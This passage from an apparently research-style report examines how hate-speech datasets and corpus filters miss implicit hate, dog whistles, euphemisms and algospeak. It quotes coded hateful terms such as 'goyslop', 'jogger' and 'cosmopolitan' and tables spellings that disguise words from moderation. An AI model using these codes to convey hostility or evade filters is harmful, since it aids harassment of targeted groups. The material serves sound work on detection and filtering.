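Latent Hatred also has doubtful labels. In one tweet, the writer asks why people don't look at Haiti, Liberia, Somalia or Chad, where Black people were free from redlining (the denial of mortgages to Black neighbourhoods in the United States). The natural inference is that the writer blames Black people, not discrimination, for their poverty. The dataset labels the tweet not hateful, so *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists its model's classification of the tweet as implicit hate among the model's errors, though that classification seems more accurate than the dataset's label.

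Relabelling exercises suggest that such cases are common. For *Digital Guardians* (2025), four experienced annotators relabelled 91 reader comments from German newspapers. Each disagreed with 16 to 26 of the existing labels and marked 18 to 45 comments as lacking enough context to judge. But annotators sometimes agree more often about implicit hate than about explicit hate, as they did when labelling 5,000 tweets with images for *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021). Their instructions explained implicit hate at greater length, and it can be hard to tell whether someone is using a slur as an insult or reclaiming it.

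Some researchers now have a language model correct the labels. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a method that finds the training examples most responsible for a detector's mistakes and replaces their labels where GPT-4o disagrees. This is far cheaper than paying people to relabel the examples, but it has the same weakness as training a small filter on a strong model's labels, and the paper acknowledges that models in this family can misread sarcasm.

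### What the datasets leave out

These datasets use "implicit" more loosely than the study of implicature does. ToxiGen applies it to any statement without a listed swear word or slur. One of its statements describes a group as "bred to be good at sports and entertainment", which is an open insult. The Latent Hatred tweet demanding an end to non-white immigration is also openly prejudiced. A detector may therefore score well on these datasets largely by catching plain statements of prejudice.

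Both datasets also cover only hostility towards groups, so neither tests for other endorsements of harm, such as encouragement of suicide or approval of fraud. The ToxiGen team designed its prompts to produce statements that name a group, but the neighbour's post about Mill Road is hostile to asylum seekers without mentioning them. ToxiGen's statements average 90 characters and Latent Hatred's are tweets, so neither dataset shows whether a detector can find three veiled sentences at the end of a long page.

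The proportion of hateful text is unrealistic too. The precision and recall of the best 2021 detector imply that it flagged nearly a fifth of the harmless tweets. With the same error rates on 10,000 web pages, of which 30 implicitly endorse harm, it would catch about 22 of the 30 and wrongly flag around 1,900 others, a precision of roughly 1 per cent. The real figure should be better, because ordinary web pages are easier to recognise as harmless than the harmless tweets of hate groups, but AUC and F1 on a balanced dataset do not reveal the problem. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) uses a sounder method, testing detectors on representative samples of posts with a measure that suits rare classes.

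### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Scores on Latent Hatred have barely changed since 2021. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (Muhamad and Sari, 2026) reports a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless tweets) of about 78 per cent for BERT. The 2021 BERT result works out at about 76 per cent on the same measure, though the two studies used slightly different selections of tweets.

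The same detectors score far lower on datasets they weren't trained on. With ordinary training on Latent Hatred, BERT scored 77.7 on that dataset but only 56.9 on SBIC, a dataset of social media posts, and 53.3 on DynaHate. This may be partly because each dataset has its own quirks. ElSherief and colleagues found, for example, that 31 per cent of SBIC posts are questions that set up a mean joke. Muhamad and Sari tried to teach BERT the meaning behind the wording. Latent Hatred includes a plain statement of what each hateful tweet implies, and their method pulls BERT's representation of a tweet towards that statement and away from similar-looking tweets with the opposite label. This raised the scores to 61.4 on SBIC and 59.2 on DynaHate. A rival method that groups tweets with shared meanings did better on SBIC, at 65.2.

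Detectors built on larger models transfer better to datasets they weren't trained on. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, trained detectors on top of models with up to seven billion parameters, many times the size of BERT. The detectors beat the previous best by at most 1.1 points when tested on the dataset they were trained on, but by as much as 20 points when tested on a different one. The cross-dataset gain matters more for filtering a web corpus, since the web will not resemble any one training set.

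Adding background information has helped less. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Brook and Markov had a language model write context for each tweet, which raised F1 on Latent Hatred by up to 3 points. Cheremetiev and colleagues found only a marginal improvement from a similar step.

There is less evidence on recent general-purpose models. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human labels on text written by other language models. The model had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.82, labelling 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. Its F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians but 0.76 for texts about Black people. Much of this material is openly hateful, so recall on implicit hate could well be lower. Latent Hatred has been public since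 2021, so newer models may have seen its labels in training, which would inflate their scores on it.

The group named in a sentence can also affect how toxic a model rates it. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, test for this by swapping one group for another in the same sentence and measuring how much the toxicity score varies. In their worked example, a sentence scores 0.88 when it is about Black people and 0.69 when it is about white people. Their remedy is a second prompt, which brings the scores to 0.72 and 0.71. But the prompt includes an instruction to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other, so the closer match is better evidence that the model followed the instruction than that its judgement improved. Equal scores also aren't always right, because a remark about cotton fields, for example, means something different when its target is Black.

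### Sorting by code and by context

Two recent projects divide implicit hate by what a detector needs to recognise it. Wei and colleagues sort it by type of code: irony, metaphor, pun, idiom, abbreviation, or argot (a community's private vocabulary). They then add descriptions and examples of these codes to a model's input.

When they asked Llama 2 models directly whether a tweet from Latent Hatred was implicit hate, the descriptions helped, but scores started very low. The 13-billion-parameter version's F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.43 at best. They did much better by training a small classifier on the model's internal activity, which gave an F1 of 0.63 without the codes and 0.70 with them for the 7-billion-parameter version. On ISHate, which draws on seven earlier datasets and has 1,238 implicit examples among some 19,000 texts, the same approach rose from 0.66 to 0.73. These small models evidently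 contain information about implicit hate that a direct question doesn't bring out. More description did not always help, because it led the models to label neutral remarks about sensitive groups as implicit hate.

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, sort comments by the information a reader needs to understand them. "Shallow" comments are clear from their wording. "Targeted" ones depend on outside knowledge, such as "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", which alludes to enslaved people thrown overboard. "Context-dependent" ones, such as "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that", could be sincere or cruel depending on the situation. A small model sends each comment to one of three detectors based on its type. The first is a lightweight classifier, the second adds a language model's explanation of the reference, and the third has a language model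 infer the missing situation using written rules it refined on training examples.

On Latent Hatred this system reached 70 per cent accuracy, against 64 per cent for GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt. It did best on targeted comments (81 per cent) and worse on context-dependent ones (68 per cent), which fits the idea that models can supply facts more easily than circumstances. It scored lowest on shallow comments (64 per cent), but that reflects the lightweight classifier, since the language model with written rules scored 71 per cent on them. Sorting errors made little difference, since overall accuracy rose by less than a percentage point when people assigned the categories by hand.

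The sorting is meant to save computing time, and the system is faster than a rival that sends more comments through several rounds of argument. It still averaged 1.84 seconds per comment on SBIC. At that rate, one copy would need more than 230 years to process the four billion documents in a corpus like Dolma, even if every document were as short as a tweet. Developers can run many copies at once, but the expense is another reason to label only a sample this way.

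## Dog whistles and euphemisms

Some veiled text depends on a single word or phrase. Suppose two more people are pleased about the fire on Mill Road. One, a candidate for the parish council, writes that "the Mill Road clearance has done the village good". "Clearance" is a euphemism, a mild expression used in place of a blunt one. It makes arson sound like planned demolition, but anyone who has heard about the fire knows what cleared the site.

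The other belongs to a small group whose members call arson "gardening". He posts that Ashby Road, where there is another hostel, could do with some gardeners. Most villagers think he is complaining about weeds, but the group understands it as a suggestion to burn the hostel. This is a dog whistle, an expression with an ordinary meaning for most readers and a second, hidden one for an in-group. A reader who knows about the fire can work out what "clearance" means, as they could with the neighbour's hint about matches, but to understand "gardeners" they also need to know the group's vocabulary.

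### Softer names for killing

The psychologist Albert Bandura explained why people use euphemisms for harm even among themselves. In his account, most people have moral standards that would make them ashamed of cruelty. They seldom give up those standards, but instead describe the cruel act so that the standards don't seem to apply to it. Bandura called this moral disengagement, and its forms include euphemistic labelling and blaming the victim. He cited an experiment in which adults behaved more aggressively when the researchers presented an assault as a game than when they called it aggression. A euphemism can therefore encourage harm even when everyone understands what it refers to.

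Nazi officials wrote "special treatment" (*Sonderbehandlung*) when they meant killing. In early 1943 Richard Korherr, a statistician working for the SS, used the phrase in a report to Heinrich Himmler on how many Jews the regime had deported and killed. Himmler's office told him to replace it with wording about transporting Jews to the Russian East and passing them through camps, presumably because too many people now understood the euphemism. The new wording made mass murder sound like rail transport, and a lexical scorer would flag little of it.

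Euphemisms are still common in talk about coercion. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) defines them as "softened terms masking coercion" and gives the example of "population transfer" for deportation. Historians also use that phrase as a neutral term, even when they condemn what happened, so its presence doesn't show that the writer approves.

### What the in-group hears

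In 2019 the American senator Josh Hawley called for an end to the "cosmopolitan experiment". Many listeners would have thought he was criticising worldly, well-travelled people, but others heard an attack on Jews. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain a theory by the linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready, in which a speaker conveys both a message and a persona, the kind of person the speaker is. Outsiders notice only the message, while insiders also recognise the persona and may use it to work out a further meaning.

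Henderson and McCready distinguish two types of dog whistle. Type I signals only the speaker's persona. "Wonder-working power", for example, lets Evangelical Christians recognize the speaker as one of them but doesn't change what the sentence claims. Type II adds to the message itself, as "cosmopolitan" does when it stands for "Jewish", so it can turn a harmless-looking sentence into an endorsement of harm. By contrast, a post about a lost cat might end with 1488, a neo-Nazi number code. The number is strong evidence about the writer and could change how a reader takes the rest of the post, but it doesn't make the post an endorsement of harm.

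The philosopher Jennifer Saul also separates intended dog whistles from unintended ones. In 1988 a television advertisement for George H. W. Bush's presidential campaign appealed to white voters' racial fears by featuring Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed violent crimes while on leave from prison. A news programme that replayed the advertisement in its election coverage could have passed on the same appeal without meaning to. People can also repeat a phrase without knowing its coded meaning. Their sentences may be identical to those of someone who does know it, so a filter that checks only the words can't distinguish between them.

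### A glossary and a substitution test

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, with more than 1,000 variant forms. The largest groups are racist (76), transphobic (73) and antisemitic (73) terms. The team then tested whether Perspective API could detect such terms in hateful sentences.

Researchers took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors. Each template has a gap for the name of a group, as in "I hate ...". They filled the gaps with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles and scored the resulting 7,665 sentences with Perspective. On average, Perspective rated the sentences with dog whistles as less toxic than those with ordinary group names, whether the dog whistles were racist, antisemitic or transphobic. Sentences with slurs also scored lower on average than those with ordinary names,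 especially when the slurs were antisemitic, perhaps because Perspective didn't recognise some slurs as names for groups.

The test is a little artificial. "I hate bankers" is milder than "I hate Jews" if the writer really means bankers, and Perspective had no way to distinguish the two meanings. The templates are also openly hostile, whereas a politician's dog whistle usually comes in a sentence as mild as Hawley's, so the test probably understates how easily real examples get past filters.

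The team also asked GPT-3, an early large language model, for the covert meanings of 480 terms and variants, using 12 prompts for each. The simplest prompt produced the covert meaning only 8.5 per cent of the time. Including a definition of dog whistles and the word "secretly" raised this to 54.3 per cent. A filter, however, has to work without being told which words on a page have a secret meaning. Across all the prompts, GPT-3 succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time on racist terms but only 22.9 per cent on transphobic ones. It also did much worse on internet slang than on the vocabulary of mainstream politics. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that it may have learned some meanings from articles exposing them, which would make it less likely to recognise newer and more obscure terms.

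In a small follow-up, the later GPT-4 correctly explained "cosmopolitan elite" and "inner cities" in politicians' remarks. It also identified "Did you see Kyle?", which sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil", as white supremacist, but explained this with an irrelevant hand sign. It had already been told in the prompt that the message contained a dog whistle.

### Why adding code words to a blocklist fails

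A developer who learned that Perspective misses these terms might simply add them to a blocklist. Suppose that the list contains one everyday phrase with a coded use and one slang term that is nearly always coded. With invented counts, and one use per page, the result would be:

| Listed term | Pages removed | Coded | Ordinary | Removals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday phrase | 100,000 | 2,000 | 98,000 | 98% |
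| Slang term | 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| Both | 100,500 | 2,450 | 98,050 | 98% |

The blocklist catches every coded use of the everyday phrase, but only 2 per cent of the phrase's uses are coded, so 98 per cent of the removals are mistakes. Adding the slang term hardly changes the overall share of mistakes because common phrases account for nearly all the pages removed.

Some of those mistakes would affect the people the filter should protect. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that the glossary includes "goy", a Yiddish word that antisemites took over, and "baby mama", which comes from African American English. They add that many listed terms may be more common in their harmless senses than in their coded ones.

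It is hard to say how much more common the innocent uses are than the coded ones. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest thing to a measurement. It searched Reddit and the records of the US Congress for the glossary's terms and found about 7 million matches. In a random sample of more than 100,000, it identified 16,550 coded uses, or roughly one in six. At that rate, about five out of six matches flagged by a blocklist would be flagged wrongly.

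The share across the whole web is probably lower, because the Reddit posts came from 45 controversial forums, some of them openly racist. The researchers also left out or reduced examples of a few terms that are almost always innocent, such as "federal reserve" in Congress and "single" on Reddit. But they designed their method to avoid false alarms, so it will have missed some coded uses.

### Telling coded uses from ordinary ones

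To build the Silent Signals dataset, researchers used GPT-4 to identify sentences that used a dog whistle in its coded sense. They gave the model a dog whistle, its coded meaning and ten sentences containing the term, and asked which sentences used the coded meaning. They repeated the question and kept only the answers that never changed. On 124 human-labelled examples covering 13 terms, this raised precision to 96.2 per cent but lowered recall somewhat. When the team checked 400 examples from the finished dataset by hand, precision was 85.3 per cent.

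Kruk and colleagues raise that figure to 89.4 per cent by counting words that seemed to be code for something other than their glossary meaning. In one example, a commenter complains that a film has made the cartoon rat Splinter seem gay and adds, "The terrorists have truly won." The researchers interpret "terrorists" as code for liberals, but the line could just as easily be a stock joke.

Most of the remaining errors occurred when speakers referred to a coded idea without endorsing it. For example, in 2001 Representative Cynthia McKinney said that people in the Muslim world feared an American "war against Islam". GPT-4 marked her use of "terrorist" as a dog whistle, although she was drawing attention to the prejudice behind it.

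People find dog whistles difficult too. The researchers showed 62 crowd workers sentences from a set of 100, half of which contained a dog whistle. The workers correctly judged whether a sentence contained one 66.8 per cent of the time, compared with 85.0 per cent for GPT-4 without any examples. They chose the correct definition 47.3 per cent of the time, while the best model, Gemini, reached 73.5 per cent when given a few examples. Datasets labelled by crowd workers therefore probably contain dog whistles that the workers marked as harmless, like the message thanking MGTOW in ToxiGen.

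### What newer models can do

Models explain coded terms much better when given examples of their use, as de Kock, Talat and colleagues found in *IYKYK* (2025). They studied the vocabulary of Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7 per cent of the Incels terms when given only a general definition of in-group language, and 90.3 per cent when given the forum's name, fuller instructions and ten example posts. The equivalent score for Stormfront was 73.5 per cent. Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols, and context helps little with a term like KLASP ("Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle").

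A corpus filter usually judges one page at a time, so it may have only one example of a term. A single example post helped considerably with Stormfront terms but made little difference with Incels terms. Examples can also mislead. "Apache" refers to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts the researchers supplied for it were about real helicopters.

A model without background knowledge may not notice that a comment has a coded meaning. *ToxiFrench* (2025) describes how GPT-4o-mini took a French comment, "No more expensive than teachers and Swedes", as a remark about prices. In some French online communities, "Swedes" is a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. A human labeller who didn't know this would probably make the same mistake.

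More recent models still miss much coded language. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested three of them on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Coded language appeared in 44.8 per cent of the posts, though much of it was not harmful. With a basic prompt, GPT-5.4 found 60 per cent of the coded posts and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the others. When the prompt also described 11 ways of hiding meaning, the model found 77 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent.

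One category of code in the study covers ordinary words, numbers and phrases that have acquired a new meaning by convention, which is close to how a dog whistle works. For example, some people use "keep yourself safe" to mean "kill yourself" because the initials are the same. Recall on posts with this kind of code was 56 per cent with the basic prompt and 71 per cent with the fuller one. For euphemisms and other indirect descriptions, it was 65 and 76 per cent. This fits the idea that euphemisms are easier to recover, but the gap is modest and some posts contained more than one kind of code.

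At these error rates, most removals would still be mistakes when coded uses are rare. If 200 of 10,000 uses of the everyday phrase in the table were coded, GPT-5.4 with the fuller prompt would catch about 154 of them and wrongly flag 980 ordinary uses. Its precision would be 14 per cent, about seven times the blocklist's, but six out of seven removals would be wrong. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, the model could wrongly flag no more than about 1.6 per cent of ordinary uses. Telling the model what the phrase might secretly mean, as Kruk and colleagues did, would probably help. GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the strongest models.

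### Who decides that a phrase is code

All these scores depend on someone's judgment of which phrases are code. Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled their list from academic research, journalism, blogs and volunteer-edited wikis. They acknowledge that they are outsiders to nearly all the groups that use the terms and that they oppose many of those groups. Insiders have little reason to correct the list, because confirming that a phrase is code would defeat its purpose.

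One disputed entry is "sex-based rights". The glossary gives its hidden meaning as "Trans people threaten cis women's rights" ("cis" means not transgender) and uses a tweet by J. K. Rowling as the example. Many people who use the phrase would say it literally means protections that women have because of their sex, such as single-sex refuges. They make this argument openly, so they would deny that anything is hidden. According to the blog post the glossary cites, the phrase sounds wholesome but is a deniable code word for bigotry. Much of this disagreement is about whether the position itself is harmful, so calling the phrase a dog whistle takes a side on that question as well as on what the words mean.

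Some entries are even closer to everyday politics. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024), a paper on finding new dog whistles, lists "cut taxes", "big government" and "election integrity". History gives reason for suspicion, since Republican politicians used phrases such as "states' rights" and "law and order" to appeal to white voters in the South after the civil rights movement made open racism politically risky. But people who simply want lower taxes have to be able to say so. A phrase's history shows that it can be code, but it is weak evidence that any one speaker is using it that way.

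Researchers also disagree about whether a dog whistle has to be deliberate. Kruk and colleagues note that some scholars require intent, while Saul and others accept unintended cases. The example Kruk and colleagues give of an intentional dog whistle shows how hard intent is to establish. In 2003 Senator Robert Byrd warned that Americans at home would face a greater threat from terrorists. The researchers say he deliberately used "terrorists" to suggest that Muslims in general are dangerous. But the sentence they quote doesn't mention Muslims, and less than two years after the September 11 attacks, Byrd could have been referring only to terrorists.

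Labellers agree more easily when a term's ordinary meaning makes no sense in the sentence. White supremacists on the forum 4chan began using the names of technology companies in place of slurs, in a campaign called Operation Google. A complaint about "googles" moving into the street is clearly not about a search engine. But the ordinary meaning of "law and order" nearly always fits, so labellers would need context that web pages often lack.

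A written definition makes labels more consistent but doesn't settle disagreement over the definition itself. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) reports that language models given carefully designed prompts and a codebook could reliably decide whether posts were antisemitic, when checked against experts' labels. They did acceptably on only some of the finer categories. The study also notes that academics and civil society groups still disagree about how to define antisemitism, and that the crisis in the Middle East has polarised the debate further. A developer who filters text with such a model adopts one side's definition, and should publish it so that others can see what the filter counts as coded language.

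## Disguised spellings and changing code words

Algospeak consists of substitute words and altered spellings that people use to get past automated moderation. They usually want every reader to understand them, whereas someone who uses a dog whistle wants most readers to miss the second meaning.

The name dates from about 2021 and people associate it mainly with TikTok, but the practice is older. According to one theory in *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022), early hackers invented leetspeak, which swaps letters for digits and symbols, to keep their pages out of keyword searches.

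*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) sorts the techniques by how they alter a word. In a simplified version, the main forms are:

| Form | Widely reported example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Respelling | seggs | sex |
| Sound-alike | leg booty | LGBT |
| Symbols | le$bian | lesbian |
| Substitute word | unalive | kill, or die by suicide |
| Substitute word | accountant | sex worker |

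The forms also build on each other. TikTok's text-to-speech voice read "le$bian" aloud as "le dollar bean", and people began to write that instead. But disguise has a limit. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) found in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that disguising more of a sentence generally made it harder for language models to understand as well as to detect.

### What a disguise does to each filter

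An exact-match list misses any spelling it doesn't contain. Developers can catch the simplest respellings by adding common variants to the list or turning symbols back into letters before matching. Neither step helps with a code word like "accountant", which is spelled correctly and nearly always used in its ordinary sense.

A word-statistics classifier such as fastText fails differently. In its basic form, it has no vector for a word that was absent from its training data, so it skips the word and averages the rest. Suppose that in "kill the lot of them", "kill" contributes 8 to the score, the other four words contribute 0, and the constant b is −1. The average is 8/5 = 1.6, so the score is σ(1.6 − 1), or about 0.65. If the writer replaces "kill" with "unalive", and "unalive" was not in the training data, the average falls to 0 and the score to σ(−1), or about 0.27. With the cut-off of 0.4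 that Soldaini and colleagues used for Dolma, the filter would delete the first version and keep the second.

Newer training data would fix this case, since "unalive" has few other uses. Developers can also train fastText on fragments of words, so that a respelling's vector partly reflects the letters it shares with the original. A substitute like "accountant" is harder to detect because it already has a vector, learned from harmless sentences about tax.

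Neural models have a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary before the model processes it. A common word such as "kill" is usually a single piece. An odd spelling breaks into several short pieces, and the model can interpret them only if it has learned what that sequence means. "Seggs" probably appears often enough on the web for large models trained on web text to have learned it, but they are less likely to have learned a spelling invented last month. Some older models also replace any character outside their vocabulary with the same "unknown" symbol, so they can't tell emojis outside it apart.

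Systems that detect dog whistles may struggle with emojis. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, no system found emoji dog whistles such as the glass of milk and the "OK" hand, both of which white supremacists have used. The researchers blame the tokenizers, particularly those with small vocabularies, but did not test that explanation separately.

### Who uses algospeak

Many people who write "unalive" are trying to talk about suicide without having their posts removed. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist, told Diana Yates of the University of Illinois that TikTok sometimes deletes or suppresses posts that mention suicide, race, gender or sex, and that this most affects people who are already marginalised. Survivors of sexual abuse have similar reasons to avoid the plain words.

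Other users disguise their wording to hide harmful content. Anti-vaccination groups on Facebook renamed themselves "dance party" or "dinner party" to avoid moderation of misinformation, and groups that promote eating disorders vary the spelling of their hashtags. Whether disguised political speech counts as harmful depends on who is judging it, as when Chinese users replace censored names with words that sound like them.

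A disguised word is poor evidence of harm. "My brother tried to unalive himself last spring" may open a plea to others to get help, while a bully can use the same verb to tell a stranger to do it. Blocking the word would remove both posts, and support groups would be among those affected. Translating it back to "kill" wouldn't solve the problem, because a word-based filter can't distinguish the plea from the taunt in plain English either.

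Algospeak can also mislead people. When TikTok users were using the word "mascara" to discuss sexual abuse, the actress Julia Fox took one such post literally, left an unsympathetic comment and later apologised.

It is uncertain how much algospeak reaches a pretraining corpus. Much of it appears in videos and captions on platforms that web crawlers copy poorly, and people writing on their own sites have less reason to use it. But some users presumably keep using it on forums and blogs, and news sites quote the terms when they explain them.

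### How a code word ages

At first, only members of the group that calls arson "gardening" know the code. Then sympathisers on other forums pick it up, and eventually the local paper explains it. The members now need a new word, while other villagers joke about gardeners and the allotment society's reputation suffers.

Sayeed, Breitholtz and colleagues (2024), in *The utility of (political) dogwhistles*, describe an idealised life cycle for dog whistles using two terms from medical testing. A dog whistle is sensitive if the intended listeners catch the hidden meaning, and specific if other people don't. Wider use can raise sensitivity but lower specificity, and once hostile outsiders recognise the code, the speaker can no longer plausibly deny the hidden meaning.

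Algospeak, which people use to evade moderation software, also goes out of date. Daniel Klug, a co-author of one of the first academic studies of algospeak, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok soon starts detecting a spelling such as "B00BS", and that people then move to new codes, images or gestures.

*Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026) traces how antisemitic and misogynistic vocabulary spreads beyond fringe forums. Benzoni wrote it for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. Open slurs mostly stayed on 4chan, because nobody could pass them off as harmless slang. Forum users had used "gorillion", which mocks the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, at a steady rate for years. Its use on X rose sharply from October 2023, when the war in Gaza began, while its use on 4chan hardly changed.

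"Goyslop" has spread further. It comes from a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites feed unhealthy food to non-Jews ("goyim"). Until the end of 2023 it appeared almost entirely on forums, but from late 2025 its use surged on X and other large platforms. One wellness creator used it in 37 videos in six months. Some people still use it to refer to the conspiracy theory, while others just mean junk food or even bad television. The suffix "-maxxing" has spread furthest, from incel forums to everyday talk about self-improvement, and extremists now attach it to new antisemitic words.

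These four cases were chosen, so they can't show how often a term spreads that far. Benzoni notes that most new terms fall out of use early. Access to data also varied widely between platforms, so the direction in which terms moved is more reliable than the exact volumes. The larger project behind the analysis used about 1,000 keywords that researchers had developed over several years, and only 30 to 50 per cent of the posts containing them were relevant.

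Benzoni also argues that filters which compare meanings instead of words will miss a term like "goyslop", because it now appears in ordinary talk about food. This is plausible, but the article reports no test of such a filter.

### One filter, many years of text

Web corpora contain text from every stage of this cycle. Most draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that repeatedly copies a large sample of the web and publishes each copy as a snapshot. Developers often combine dozens of snapshots from different years and run one filter over all of them. Pages can be much older than the snapshot they appear in, so a crawl from 2024 may include a forum thread from 2009.

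In 2020, racists adopted "jogger" as a code word for Black people after three white men chased and killed Ahmaud Arbery, who was out running. A filter trained in 2018 would not have learned to flag the word. One trained on racist posts from 2021 might flag it, but would then tend to flag running blogs from 2012 as well. The word "goyslop" is strong evidence of antisemitism on a forum page from 2022 but weaker evidence in a recipe video from 2026, so a threshold that suits one of those years will be wrong for the other.

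A language model with a written policy has this problem in a milder form, since its knowledge of slang also stops at some date. A developer could give the model each page's date and a glossary that records when each coded meaning appeared. But many pages don't have a reliable date, and somebody still has to notice the new terms.

### Finding terms that nobody has listed

In the test from *Making FETCH! Happen*, a system receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles in it, and has to find the rest. The researchers used three collections. The first has roughly 16,000 Reddit posts, all of which contain a dog whistle because they come from the Silent Signals dataset. The second has about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The third has seven million tweets, of which one million contain a possible dog whistle.

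The researchers' own system, EarShot, works in stages:

1. It converts every post into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. For each post with a known dog whistle, it finds the post with the nearest vector.
3. It then either asks a language model to list the dog whistles in those neighbouring posts, or discards the posts that a classifier or language model judges harmless and extracts keywords from the rest.

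They scored the results with F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because a person would have to check each suggestion. These are the best results on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Collection | Best older method, F0.5 | EarShot precision | EarShot recall | EarShot F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.9 | 20.3 | 56.3 | 23.3 |
| Gab | 1.9 | 14.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Twitter | 2.5 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

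EarShot beat the older methods in every test, but only its Reddit score looks useful, and that came from a corpus with a dog whistle in every post, which no real corpus has. On Twitter it found almost none of the missing terms. Asking a language model directly raised recall on Twitter to 60 per cent, but precision fell below 1 per cent, so a reviewer would have to read more than a hundred suggestions to find each correct one.

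EarShot's weakness comes partly from its design. On Gab and Twitter, its best version used a hate speech classifier to discard harmless-looking posts before searching for code words, but classifiers of this kind miss dog whistles. On Gab, EarShot mostly returned open slurs, while Word2Vec, a much simpler method that looks for words used in similar contexts, found subtler terms.

The test is also easier than the real task because the missing terms come from published lists, which the language models may have seen in training. Even so, the systems tended to find old terms and often missed newer ones, including "jogger" and "save women's sports" (which is as disputable a code phrase as "sex-based rights"). The language models had at most 13 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. Current ones would probably score higher, but they would still have to use the posts to work out any term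 coined after their training.

### Watching a known term change

Another approach is to take a known code word and measure how its use changes. In *Who leads?*, Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues (2025) studied three Swedish expressions on two discussion forums from 2010 to 2024. Flashback has a strong anti-immigrant tendency, while Familjeliv ("family life") is mostly about parenting and everyday matters. The expressions were "re-migration", which can mean deportation; "enrich", used sarcastically for crime by immigrants; and "globalist", which has several hidden meanings, one of which is antisemitic.

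To pin down the hidden meanings, the team used a survey in which 900 Swedes replaced each expression with other words that kept the sense of the sentence. Those who understood "re-migration" in its coded sense offered words like "deportation". The researchers then computed a score for each quarter and forum:

intensity = 1 − θ/π

Here θ is the angle between the average vector for the expression's uses in that quarter and the average vector for the coded replacements. The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles.

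Changes in the terms' meanings on Flashback helped to predict changes on Familjeliv three to nine months later, but not the other way round. The result was statistically significant for "enrich" and "re-migration" but not for "globalist". The evidence is strongest for "enrich", which had 1,134 uses on Familjeliv. "Globalist" appeared there only 122 times over the whole period, so the team had to fill in values for quarters with no uses. The pattern doesn't prove that users carried the meanings from one forum to the other, since users of both may have reacted to the same news at different speeds. Still, a developer who monitored radical forums might get a few months' warning about some terms.

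### A measurement across crawl snapshots

A search found no studies that track coded vocabulary across Common Crawl snapshots, though one may exist. Researchers have already built much of what such a study would need. *DUKweb* (2021) provides yearly word counts and meaning vectors from the UK Web Archive, which show the meaning of "blackberry" shifting sharply in 2004. *DHPLT* (2026) offers similar data in many languages for three periods of web text. In its example, "AI" often appeared near words about video games in the early 2010s, but by 2020 it was closer to "algorithms".

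Average vectors alone would not be enough for code words. "Blackberry" moved because the phone took over a large share of its uses. If 2 per cent of the uses of "jogger" are coded, the average will barely move. A study would have to examine individual uses, roughly as follows:

1. Choose coded terms whose first known use has a date, including respellings and everyday words, along with ordinary words of similar frequency for comparison.
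2. Count each term in every snapshot before and after filtering, and date the pages themselves where possible.
3. Draw a random sample of uses for each term and period, and have trained people label them as coded, ordinary, quoted or impossible to tell. They should record separately whether the passage endorses harm.
4. Multiply the count by the coded share to estimate the number of coded uses.
5. Run filters from different years on the same samples and compare their recall and false alarms by period.

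Suppose a snapshot contains 60,000 uses of "jogger" and 10 out of a sample of 500 are coded. The estimate is 1,200 coded uses, but with so few in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 600 to 2,200. Rare codes would need larger samples, or a language model to pick out likely cases. If a model were used, people would also have to check some of the uses it rejected. The total would still be a minimum, because it would leave out every code word the researchers didn't know.

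## Hostility argued in a polite or scholarly style

Code words and altered spellings at least leave something unusual on the page for a filter to learn. A polite argument may leave nothing. Suppose that a retired solicitor writes to the parish newsletter:

> A council's first duty is to keep its residents safe. Burglaries on Mill Road rose in every year that the hostel was open.

Both sentences may be true, and every word has its usual meaning. Many readers will still conclude that the asylum seekers were the burglars and that the village is better off without them.

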